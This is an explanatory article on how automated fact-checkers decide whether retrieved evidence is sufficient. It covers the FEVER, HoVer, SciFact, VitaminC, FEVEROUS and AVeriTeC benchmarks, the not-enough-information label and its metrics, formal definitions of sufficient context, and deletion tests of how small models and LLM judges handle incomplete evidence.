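# How automated fact-checkers judge whether evidence is sufficient

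## How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict

An automated fact-checker takes a written claim, searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and returns a verdict. Researchers mostly present it as an aid for people who already check claims by hand. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) name fact-checkers, moderators and citizen journalists as people it could help, and argue for automation because resources for manual checking are scarce.

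Most systems decide whether the passages support the claim, refute it, or do not settle it. The third verdict is usually called "not enough information" (NEI). Unlike a verdict of supported or refuted (a decisive verdict), NEI describes only the passages and not the claim, so it can be correct even when the claim is true.

### From claim to verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with a made-up claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". A checker needs all three of these passages to settle it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A claim that can be settled only by combining facts from several passages is called a multi-hop claim.

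The fact-checker first retrieves passages related to the claim. The older method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. A newer method converts the claim and the passages into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and ranks the passages by their closeness to the claim. Many systems merge the two rankings. In the Acme case, the passage about Alder is hard to find because the only content word it shares with the claim is "France", which also appears in every other passage about France in the collection. A single search may miss it. Some systems therefore search again, using a language model to read the passages already found and write a query for the missing fact, which here is the country Alder is in.

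A single search is much more likely to miss needed evidence when a claim combines more facts. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) measured this in *HoVer*, using claims that need two, three or four Wikipedia articles. Their word-matching retriever returned 100 articles per claim. It found all the articles needed for 80% of the two-article claims, 39% of the three-article claims and 15% of the four-article claims.

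The system then selects a small evidence set from a longer list of candidate passages, and the model that gives the verdict reads only that set. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, the set contains at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. A needed passage can still be lost at this step, even though the search found it. Selection favours passages that resemble the claim, and the sentence about Alder doesn't resemble it much.

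The judge, the last model in the pipeline, then reads the claim and the evidence set and returns a verdict. Given all three passages, it should answer supported. If the last passage put Alder in Belgium instead, it should answer refuted. If the evidence set holds only the first two passages, it should answer NEI, even though Mira was born in France. Pavlíček and colleagues add a program that replaces a decisive verdict with NEI when the judge's own reply does not back it up.

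Descriptions of these systems divide the process differently. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes two modules, a retriever and a verifier. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds an earlier stage in which a language model splits a complex claim into sub-claims before any search begins. Such a split is of limited help with the Acme claim, because the system has to find out who the founder was before it can look up the founder's birthplace.

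### The FEVER dataset

Much of the research on NEI verdicts goes back to one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. It has 185,445 claims, all written for the dataset. An annotator saw one sentence from a popular page and wrote short claims from it, each about a single fact. The annotator then altered those claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping one thing for another, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become a claim that he visited France.

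In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough info (NEI). For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice, which serve as the reference evidence. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the words "true" and "false" because they considered Wikipedia only one of the sources worth consulting.

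A claim can have several sets of reference evidence, each complete by itself. The annotators' guidelines use the example of the claim that George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. According to the guidelines, two sentences together are sufficient, one about his command of the Continental Army and one that gives his date of birth. A single sentence that introduces him as a politician, soldier and first president is also supposed to be sufficient, but as printed it contains no birth year. Wikipedia normally puts the dates in brackets after the name, and some processing step probably removed them. A person who already knows when Washington was born can easily miss the omission.

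Most FEVER claims are simpler than the Acme example. Only 16.82% need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page.

Annotators were also instructed to apply common sense to the evidence but no knowledge of the world beyond it. They asked themselves whether, given only the selected sentences, they had stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships, and the annotator should choose NEI unless there is more explicit evidence. A different birthplace does refute a claim about birthplace, because a person has only one. For the same reason, an Alder in Belgium would refute the Acme claim. It isn't obvious why the inference about birthplace counts as common sense and the one about nationality as world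 knowledge, and the guidelines settle such cases mostly by example.

To test consistency, five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, given that each person also had to find the evidence. Finding the evidence was the weaker part of their work. For 1% of the data, expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence. Judged against the experts' selections, 95% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had chosen were right, but they had found only 72% of the usable sentences.

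This matters most for NEI (not enough info), the label meant for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia can settle. In practice, annotators used it when they found nothing that settled the claim, and their guidelines advised spending no more than two or three minutes on each one. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that volunteers rechecked 618 claims after a competition on the dataset and found 87 labelled NEI for which Wikipedia did contain an answer. The volunteers looked only at claims that at least one competing system had got wrong, and favoured those that many had, so the rate for the whole dataset is surely lower.

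### The FEVER score

The competition's main measure, the FEVER score, rewards finding the evidence together with giving the right verdict. Write $y$ for the reference label and $\hat{y}$ for the system's verdict, $\hat{E}$ for the sentences the system hands in, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the collection of complete reference sets. For each claim,

$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } \left(y = \text{NEI} \ \text{ or } \ E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathcal{E}\right),\\
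0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

and the system's result is the average over all claims. A decisive verdict earns the point only if at least one complete reference set is among the sentences handed in. A correct NEI earns it with any sentences or none.

The original FEVER system chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to show complete evidence. In the competition, the best of 23 teams scored 64.21%. A program that answered NEI to every claim would have scored 33.33%, because each label covered a third of the test claims. Eight teams and the organisers' own baseline scored lower than that.

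A larger problem arises when retrieval fails. Suppose a system finds that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, but misses the passage that puts Alder in France. The score is 0 whether the judge guesses "supported" or correctly answers NEI based on the evidence it has. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) criticize joint scores in general for disregarding the model's prediction whenever the retrieved evidence is insufficient. The judge's behavior is of most interest in those cases.

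When a claim's correct label is "not enough information" (NEI), FEVER gives a system the same point whether its search returned nothing or its judge read a closely related passage and recognised that a fact was missing. Its successor, *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), is stricter because annotators mark the most relevant passages for NEI claims too, and systems must retrieve those passages to score.

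Even when the retrieved sentences include a complete set of evidence, the judge may not have used it. According to the comparison in the FEVEROUS paper, a classifier that reads only the claim gets about 62% of labels right on FEVER, while always choosing the most common label would get 33%. The classifier can therefore infer a good deal about the label from the claim's wording. On the FEVEROUS dataset, the same kind of classifier gets 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label, so careful dataset construction can remove most of these wording clues.

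### Later benchmarks

Later datasets such as SciFact and VitaminC kept FEVER's general scheme but took their claims from different sources. For SciFact, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (*Fact or Fiction*, 2020) had annotators turn sentences that cite research papers into 1,409 short scientific claims, and checked them against the abstracts of the cited papers. For VitaminC, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, 2021) collected edits that changed a fact in a Wikipedia sentence. Annotators wrote claims whose verdict changes with the edit, so a judge that ignores the evidence cannot get both versions right.

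| Benchmark | Introduced by | Source of the claims | Label for insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Wadden and colleagues | Citation sentences in scientific papers | NOINFO |
| HoVer | Jiang and colleagues | Question–answer pairs from HotpotQA, an earlier dataset, rewritten as claims | None of its own; NOT-SUPPORTED covers refuted and NEI |
| VitaminC | Schuster and colleagues | Edits to Wikipedia sentences | Not enough information |
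| FEVEROUS | Aly and colleagues | Wikipedia text and tables | Not Enough Info |
| AVeriTeC | Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Articles by 50 fact-checking organisations | Not enough evidence |

HoVer has no separate label for "not enough information" (NEI) because its annotators could not apply one reliably. When another annotator relabeled 100 of the claims, the new labels matched the majority labels only 63% of the time. Merging the refuted and NEI classes raised agreement to 90%. AVeriTeC, by contrast, has four labels, including one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

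Despite their similar names, NEI in FEVER describes a claim in relation to all of Wikipedia, while NOINFO in SciFact describes a claim in relation to one abstract and leaves open what the rest of the literature says. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, define NEI as a property of the claim and the evidence set together. A judge needs this definition because it is given only the claim and that evidence. Under this definition, the same claim can be NEI with one evidence set and supported with another, as the Acme claim is. The way dataset makers produce evidence sets for their NEI examples therefore matters a great deal.

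In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) criticizes FEVER, FEVEROUS, SciFact and AVeriTeC for providing clean and complete evidence. This is mostly a fair description of their reference evidence, but it is less accurate when a system has to search for evidence itself. The baseline system for FEVEROUS retrieved complete evidence for only 29% of the test claims, so it mostly judged claims from partial evidence.

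### Measuring NEI verdicts, and two ways to get them wrong

Claims labeled "not enough information" (NEI) make up a third of FEVER's test set, by design, but only 6.2% of AVeriTeC's. When so few claims are NEI, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system identifies them, so researchers measure performance on each label separately.

Take 100 claims, 20 of which have the reference label NEI. Suppose a judge answers NEI 16 times and is right in 12 of those cases, and that 70 of its 84 decisive verdicts are right as well. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, is 82%. Recall for NEI is the share of the true NEI claims that the judge caught, 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of its NEI answers that were correct, 12 of 16, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

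$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.
$$

If 20% of claims are labeled NEI (not enough information), a judge that never gives that label can still reach 80% accuracy, with an NEI recall of zero. A judge that always answers NEI has perfect recall on that label, 20% precision and an F1 of 0.33. Papers often report macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, or balanced accuracy, the average of their recalls. Both measures give every label equal weight, however rare it is.

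In FEVEROUS, the best version of the baseline judge, when given the reference evidence, had an F1 of 0.89 on supported claims, 0.87 on refuted claims and 0.34 on claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI). Only 501 of the 7,890 claims it was scored on were NEI, so a judge that never used that label could still be right about 94% of the time if it classified every other claim correctly.

In the invented example, the judge's mistakes over NEI fall into two groups. In the first, it gave eight NEI claims a decisive verdict on too little evidence. It would make the same error on the Acme claim if it answered "supported" without a passage giving Alder's location. In the second, it answered NEI on four claims with a decisive label. The benchmark counts all four as mistakes, but the judge was wrong to abstain only if it had enough evidence. Answering NEI with all three Acme passages would be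 an error, but the same answer would be correct if retrieval had missed the passage about Alder. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether the evidence set was sufficient.

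## What makes evidence sufficient

An evidence set is sufficient for a claim if someone can determine from it whether the claim is true or false, using only an ordinary understanding of language and inference and no outside facts. Otherwise, the right verdict is "not enough information" (NEI).

Sufficiency, like NEI, depends on both the claim and the evidence set, so the right verdict on a real claim can change with the passages, as it does for the Acme claim. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) took 661 factual claims from ChatGPT's answers and gave annotators five automatically retrieved passages for each. The passages were enough to settle 439 of the claims. The annotators had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222, of which 125 turned out to be true. For those 125, the correct verdict was NEI on the original passages and supported on the passages the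 annotators found. The share of unsettled claims, about a third, is probably higher than usual, because Wang and colleagues picked many of the answers for having few claims that automatic retrieval could support.

### Relevant evidence that settles nothing

Relevance is a much weaker condition than sufficiency, because a passage is relevant if it bears on the claim at all. Wang and colleagues give the example "Elon Musk is the founder, CEO, and chief engineer of SpaceX". A passage that calls Musk the CEO of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter is relevant, and they label it "partial support". But it doesn't establish whether he is the founder or chief engineer of SpaceX, so the claim as a whole is "not enough information" (NEI).

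A passage can also be insufficient when it comes from a good source, matches the claim's subject and contains the right sort of number. In *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) discuss the claim that over 300,000 slaveholders were fighting in the Union army when Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A web search returned two journal articles. One put the number of black soldiers in the Union army at 184,000, and the other put the number of slaveholders in the South at no more than 300,000. Neither gives the number of slaveholders in the Union army. The fact-checking site PolitiFact eventually consulted historians and rejected the claim.

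Some judges have explicit instructions about when evidence is sufficient. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) allows a verdict of supported only when the cited passages establish the whole claim. A passage about the planet Mercury is irrelevant to a claim about the element mercury, and a measurement from another year may not settle a claim about this year.

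### The definition of sufficient context

The best-known definition of sufficiency concerns questions, not claims. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context $C$ (the retrieved text) sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ exists that is plausible in the light of $C$:

$$
\text{sufficient}(Q, C) \iff \exists A' \text{ such that } C \text{ makes } A' \text{ a plausible answer to } Q.
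$$

A "plausible" answer is of the right kind, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. Informally, a sufficient context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer, and a context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Sufficiency is different from entailment, the usual test of whether a text supports a statement. An entailment test checks whether the context establishes a particular answer, while sufficiency requires only that the context provide some answer. For example, a benchmark's reference answer may be about one of two people with the same name, while the retrieved passages describe the other. Those passages answer the question, but they don't entail the reference answer. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference answer to test.

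A claim can be treated as a yes-or-no question, and evidence is sufficient if it settles the answer either way. Testing only whether the evidence entails the claim misses evidence that refutes it. Passages that put Mira's birthplace in Belgium fail that test for the Acme claim, but they are sufficient because they refute it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to scientific claims. One of their models is a sufficiency rater, meaning it scores only whether the collected evidence is enough. The system gives its verdict in a later step.

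Joren and colleagues work through three hard cases, and each is worth restating as a claim.

A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient evidence for the claim "Bob was born in New York", because the reader would have to assume a link between her birthplace and his. The evidence becomes sufficient if the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. This example also applies to fact-checking and has the same structure as the Acme claim.

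In a harder case, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context places Ali in Paris. Joren and colleagues count this as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they count it as sufficient, since it is then "almost certain" that Ali lives in France. But France was already a plausible answer without the train journey, at least if "plausible" means only an answer of the right kind, so the example relies on a stricter requirement than the formal definition contains. The train journey is not conclusive either, since somebody from Paris, Texas, could be on holiday in France.

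In the third case, the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the context describes two Mias, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because a system can answer for whichever Mia the user meant. A chatbot can give both answers, but a fact-checker has to return one verdict, so this part of the definition doesn't transfer to claims. The context supports the claim "Mia plays volleyball" for the Californian but leaves it open for the New Yorker, who may also play volleyball. The verdict should be NEI unless something shows which Mia the claim is about.

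Real claims have this problem too. Singh and colleagues cite a Florida politician's claim that "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter", for which a search engine returned pages about Manhattan. They point out that omitting the context the original fact-checkers had from a dataset can change a claim's correct label. The fact-checkers knew which Midtown and which quarter the claim referred to, but a judge that receives only the sentence may be unable to tell. If the dataset also copies the fact-checkers' verdict, a reasonable answer of NEI counts as an error.

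### Sufficient evidence for something false

Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a context that contains a false answer can still be sufficient. They allow this deliberately because a deployed system has no correct answer to compare with, and reference answers in benchmarks are sometimes wrong.

The same rule is acceptable for a fact-checker's judge alone, because the judge's task is to compare a claim with an evidence set. A judge that puts its memorised knowledge ahead of the passages is doing a different task. The rule is riskier for the whole system than it is in question answering, because people tend to check claims that are already circulating, and unreliable pages repeat those claims. If retrieval returns three such pages, the evidence is sufficient and the verdict is "supported", without any step failing.

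Singh and colleagues argue that evidence must be reliable as well as relevant. One of their examples is a claim, made about Oscar Pistorius's murder trial in South Africa, that premeditation can form "in the twinkling of an eye". The best two search results were a transcript of a television news show and a comment from a member of the public. Both roughly supported the claim, but the comment was about American law, and the transcript didn't specify which country's law was meant. PolitiFact rated the claim mostly false, and its sources included a South African law firm's page that the search had not returned.

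It seems best to keep reliability as a separate check on what enters the evidence set. If it were part of sufficiency, an NEI verdict could mean either that the passages leave a gap or that they are unreliable, and these problems need different remedies. The check also has to cover sources that agree. Wang and colleagues describe weighing the reliability of sources when passages conflict, but that doesn't help when all the retrieved passages repeat the same error.

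### How well models judge sufficiency

To test whether a model can recognise sufficient context, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, without looking at the reference answers. They made the set hard on purpose, often by including text that names the right people or places but doesn't answer the question. The published rates correspond to 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts, which gives these counts:

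| Rater | Sees the reference answer? | Correct (of 115) | Insufficient contexts it accepted (of 53) | Sufficient contexts it rejected (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions and one worked example | No | 107 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | No | 101 | 10 | 4 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 95 | 3 | 17 |
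| Search for the reference answer in the text | Yes | 93 | 7 | 15 |

The best result, 107 of 115, is an accuracy of 93%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. When the entailment model called a context sufficient, it was right 45 times out of 48 (a precision of 0.938), but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts (a recall of 0.726), even though it had the reference answer. High precision and lower recall are to be expected from a test for one particular answer, because a context that entails the reference answer must be sufficient, but a context can also be sufficient for a different answer.

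These results are dated because Gemini 1.5 Pro is a model from 2024. The test also covered only questions. Joren and colleagues then used the rater to study when models answer and when they abstain.

More recent work has tested newer raters, but without a comparable set of human labels. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, Zhang and Sun (2026) deleted a passage needed to answer each question from the document collection, along with any other passages they found that stated the same fact. A rater then decided whether to accept an answer based on the remaining evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted an answer for 2.3% of the questions with deleted evidence on one dataset and 5.4% on another. The much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 6.3% and 9.8%. So newer raters seldom accept evidence that is missing a necessary fact, at least when the system has gathered that evidence one required fact at a time.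 The test is less informative about how often raters reject sufficient evidence, because a rejection when nothing was deleted may mean only that retrieval had failed.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, compared raters' judgments of the same evidence. They took 858 questions from conversations and formed five contexts for each, one from the reference documents and one from each of four retrievers. Raters labeled each context by whether it supported the core of the reference answer fully, partly or not at all. The two main raters, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, gave the same label 70% of the time, a kappa of 0.44. Kappa rose to 0.74 when contexts that a rater had labeled partial were excluded. The raters therefore mostly agree on clear cases and differ over how much of an answer is enough.

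The same experiment shows that evidence can be sufficient without including the reference documents. Among contexts that contained none of these documents, phi-4 judged 28% sufficient for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. One question was why glucose meters respond to glucose and not to other sugars. The retriever had found a document explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with D-glucose, but the benchmark listed that document as irrelevant. To check that phi-4 wasn't judging too many contexts sufficient, Kochergin and Konovalov had a small model answer questions from these contexts for every retriever except the strongest. The small model was right 62–67% of the time when phi-4 had judged the context sufficient, and 23–30% of the time when phi-4 had not.

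Pavlíček and colleagues avoid raters and count an evidence set as sufficient when it contains a complete set of reference evidence. This guards against lenient ratings, but it misses evidence sets that settle a claim in a way the annotators didn't record.

### Why passages can't be scored one by one

Scoring each passage separately and then combining the scores fails for multi-hop claims. The sentence that places Alder in France mentions neither Mira nor Acme, so by itself it looks neutral towards the claim that Acme's founder was born in France. Systems commonly keep only the highest score, which here comes from one of the two passages about Mira. That score stays the same whether or not the Alder sentence is included, so the system can't tell sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence. If the system averages the scores instead, one passage that clearly refutes a claim counts for little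 among nine neutral ones.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compared ways of judging sufficiency on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA questions. Each example pairs an answer with passages that support it, contradict it or are insufficient, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. Scoring each passage separately and keeping the highest score gave a macro-F1 of 0.59, and averaging the scores gave 0.65. A model of the same type that read all the passages together reached 0.89. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 0.73 on a sample of the examples.

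Qiu and colleagues' own method scores passages separately, then feeds a summary of the scores, such as the strongest support and the amount of disagreement, to a small classifier. It reached 0.90, or 0.91 after calibration. The summary also includes information from the retriever. Without that information, the result fell to 0.84, no better than a simpler version of their method that only pools the passage scores. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how they built the dataset. The model that read all the passages together provides stronger evidence for judging the set as a whole.

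Zhang and Sun give a more exact account of why the whole set matters. A question comes with rules, each of which lists facts that jointly yield another fact. To find out which of two films came out first, a system needs both release dates, and a context that names both films and dates one of them is no use. Start with the facts that the passages in $E$ state, add the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. Call the result $\mathrm{Cl}(E)$. In Zhang and Sun's definition a context is sufficient if this closure contains the answer. For a claim $c$, the natural counterpart is

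$$
E \text{ is sufficient for } c \iff \text{exactly one of } c \text{ and } \neg c \text{ is in } \mathrm{Cl}(E).
$$

The rule for the Acme claim has three premises, and it yields no conclusion when the evidence supports only two of them, however well the passages match the claim. Zhang and Sun also prove that a system cannot reliably tell sufficient from insufficient evidence if it records only that each fact bears on the conclusion, and not that the conclusion needs all of them. Such a system cannot distinguish "a and b together yield c" from "either a or b yields c".

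The words "exactly one" matter because a new passage can change the verdict on a claim. Suppose a fourth passage gives Mira's birthplace as Ghent, in Belgium. The closure now contains both the Acme claim and its negation, so the verdict should go back to NEI unless there is reason to prefer one passage. In Zhang and Sun's framework, a sufficient context stays sufficient whatever is added to it, but a separate rule can withhold the answer when a rival value has at least as much support. The result for the user is much the same, so two papers can differ on whether a contradictory evidence set is "sufficient" and still agree on what the system should do.

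Only a conflict over something the claim depends on has this effect. If two passages disagree about the year Mira founded Acme, that does not weaken the evidence for her birthplace. Similarly, in *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, only a relevant, unresolved conflict blocks an answer.

### How much is enough

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on how sure the fact-checker has to be. In a simple model, let $p$ be the probability of the claim given the evidence, and let $\tau$ be a threshold above one half. The verdict is supported if $p \ge \tau$, refuted if $p \le 1 - \tau$, and NEI in between. Suppose that 98% of people whom a text places in "Paris", with no further detail, live in France. If a text places Ali in "Paris" in this way, the claim that Ali lives in France is supported at a threshold of 0.95, but the same text leads to a verdict of NEI at 0.99.

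Benchmarks and prompts define sufficiency in words, and not always consistently. FEVER's test is whether the evidence gives stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. Taken literally, that sets a threshold barely above one half. Yet the guidelines label the Shakira example NEI, though most people would take "Colombian singer" as some reason to doubt that she is Canadian. The verifier prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) is stricter, accepting a claim only if the evidence states it explicitly or the claim follows directly. This standard isn't really a probability threshold, since "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't name the country, however few people live in Paris, Texas.

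In science, sufficiency may also depend on how many studies agree. Ai and colleagues collected claims labeled according to the consensus of a field, as recorded in databases that experts maintain. In one of the databases, a claim counts as supported only if at least five papers agree on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 claims from molecular biology, reading one expert-chosen abstract for each, and matched the consensus on 60.3% of them. Some of the mismatches were the model's mistakes, because it was too ready to refute claims for which it found no explicit support. But even a perfect reading of one abstract shows only what that abstract establishes. That would be sufficient in SciFact, which judges each claim against a single abstract, but not in a test of consensus.

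Human annotators can reach a common standard, at least for a yes-or-no decision. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed 94.8% of the time on whether a passage was really insufficient, but much less often on the kind of insufficiency.

Models differ more in what they rate as sufficient. Kochergin and Konovalov had different models rate the same contexts from the weakest retriever. Of the contexts with no reference document, Qwen3-14B rated 84% insufficient, phi-4 68% and the small Qwen3-4B only 36%, excluding any that the model rated partial. Some of this spread is error. When they swapped in documents from an unrelated conversation, one small model still rated 31% of the contexts sufficient. Qwen3-14B accepted none of them and phi-4 about 4%, so the gap between these two more likely comes from how complete an answer each requires.

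## Evidence with a needed part missing

Raters disagree most about partial evidence, which is on the right subject but lacks a fact the claim needs. An example is the Acme claim with only two of its three passages.

To test how a judge handles missing evidence, researchers can delete part of the evidence that settles a claim and check whether the judge changes its verdict to NEI. Atanasova and colleagues introduced this test for fact-checking models in 2022. Deletion can also produce NEI examples for a dataset. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues examine how the way such examples are made limits what a judge can learn from them.

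### The deletion test

Atanasova and colleagues deleted either a whole sentence or a short phrase from the evidence. FEVER's evidence on the claim "The Endless River is an album by a band formed in 1967" has two sentences. One attributes the album to Pink Floyd, and the other gives 1965 as the year the band formed. Together they refute the claim, but neither is enough alone.

Atanasova and colleagues removed only phrases that a sentence can lose and still be grammatical. For example, the sentence "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster" refutes the claim that Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, but without "in 1935" it doesn't. They used software that labels parts of speech and sentence structure to find prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifying nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numbers. They found parts of dates with simple search patterns. The shortened text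 has to stay fluent because a model might otherwise react to the broken sentence instead of the missing fact. They also chose not to replace words, because a new word could change the verdict by itself.

Evidence can remain sufficient after part of it is deleted. For example, "sentenced to four years in federal prison" still supports the claim that the man received a federal prison sentence without the word "four". Three annotators therefore judged whether each shortened text was still sufficient, using no outside knowledge. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.81.

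Atanasova and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three small language models from 2018 and 2019 that need training for each task. They trained each model separately on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, and tested the models only on claims that all three had classified correctly with the full evidence. They then collected 1,000 cases in which all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, 1,000 in which all three treated it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which they disagreed. The labelled collection is called SufficientFacts.

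| The models' view of the shortened evidence | Annotators found it insufficient | Annotators found it sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: insufficient | 972 | 28 |
| All three: sufficient | 430 | 570 |
| Models disagreed | 823 | 177 |

The three models were nearly always right when they all called the evidence insufficient, but wrong 43% of the time when they all called it sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases for each row of the table, so it doesn't measure how often such models miss gaps in ordinary use.

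When all three models accepted the evidence, they were wrong more often if a sentence had been deleted than if a phrase had. Annotators found the evidence insufficient in 275 of 400 of these cases with a deleted sentence (69%) and 155 of 600 with a deleted phrase (26%). The rate was highest for sentence deletions in HoVer, at 156 of 200 (78%). HoVer's claims combine facts from several articles, so most of these failures are like the Acme example.

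The models detected 63% of the gaps left by removed dates but only 21% of those left by removed adverbs. One likely reason is that a claim containing a date needs a date in the evidence, whereas evidence missing only an adverb still matches almost all the claim's other words. For example, one claim says that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. ALBERT was the best of the three models at detecting gaps and the worst at recognising sufficient evidence, and BERT was the reverse, so some of the difference between them comes from how readily they call evidence insufficient rather than how well they judge it.

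One error concerns the claim that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. After the deletion, the evidence reads "The album was originally released on 2 April 1990." This doesn't name a record company, so the annotators labeled it NEI, but BERT answered supported. Models trained on such datasets tend to answer supported when the claim and the evidence share many words, as they do here. In other cases the model may have barely used the evidence, since BERT accepted 36% of the HoVer claims in SufficientFacts when given no evidence.

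Irrelevant evidence is easier to recognise than incomplete evidence. When Atanasova and colleagues gave the models evidence belonging to another claim, the models detected the problem in 70–98% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. More recent judges do about as well. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld all the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, and the systems they compared still gave decisive verdicts on 7–14% of the claims.

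### Training on evidence with and without the missing fact

Atanasova and colleagues also used deletion to create training data, without paying for new labels. To train BERT, for example, they did the following:

1. Take a claim with its full reference evidence and keep the original label.
2. Delete a sentence or phrase. If both RoBERTa and ALBERT judge the rest insufficient, add the shortened evidence as an NEI example. In HoVer, which has no NEI label, the label is NOT-SUPPORTED.
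3. Find the sentence in the source document that shares the most words with the claim, and add it to the full evidence. The original label still applies.
4. Use that added sentence alone as another NEI example, so that the model learns not to rely on shared words.

The second step depends on the asymmetry in the table. When the models agree that evidence is insufficient, they are right 97% of the time, so they can label new examples, but their agreement that evidence is sufficient would be unreliable.

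They tried two ways of using these examples: adding them to the ordinary training data, and contrastive learning, an extra training objective that brings the model's internal representations of the two sufficient versions closer together and pushes the insufficient ones away. Adding them to the training data worked better in most cases.

According to the abstract, F1 for judging sufficiency improved by up to 17.8 points, but the largest gain in the results table is 16.8, for BERT on HoVer, from 58.2 to 75.0. Verdicts on the original test sets improved by up to 2.6 points, and mostly by less than one. Small gains are expected there because those test sets supply complete evidence, which leaves few gaps to detect.

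Some errors remained after the training. One claim says that the developers of a theory in physics included "a man knighted in the year 1920". The shortened evidence mentions that William Henry Bragg was knighted but doesn't give the year. RoBERTa labeled the claim "supported" before the training and after both versions of it.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) later reported an apparently much better result on SufficientFacts, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reaching an F1 of 0.908 on the insufficient cases. However, about 74% of SufficientFacts is insufficient, so a program that always answered "insufficient" would get an F1 of about 0.85 on the whole collection.

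### Partial evidence and large language models

Large language models have replaced these small classifiers in most recent systems. They contain far more factual information, which creates a new risk that they will fill in a fact missing from the evidence. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims that each need several pieces of evidence, giving models either the complete set or a random part of it. The table shows the share of complete sets each model accepted and the share of incomplete sets it rejected.

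| Source of the claims | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Entailment model (NLI-xlarge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 97% / 34% | 85% / 68% | 87% / 79% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia) | 68% / 85% | 44% / 97% | 55% / 96% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 82% / 75% | 67% / 95% | 82% / 90% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 48% / 84% | 31% / 98% | 48% / 95% |

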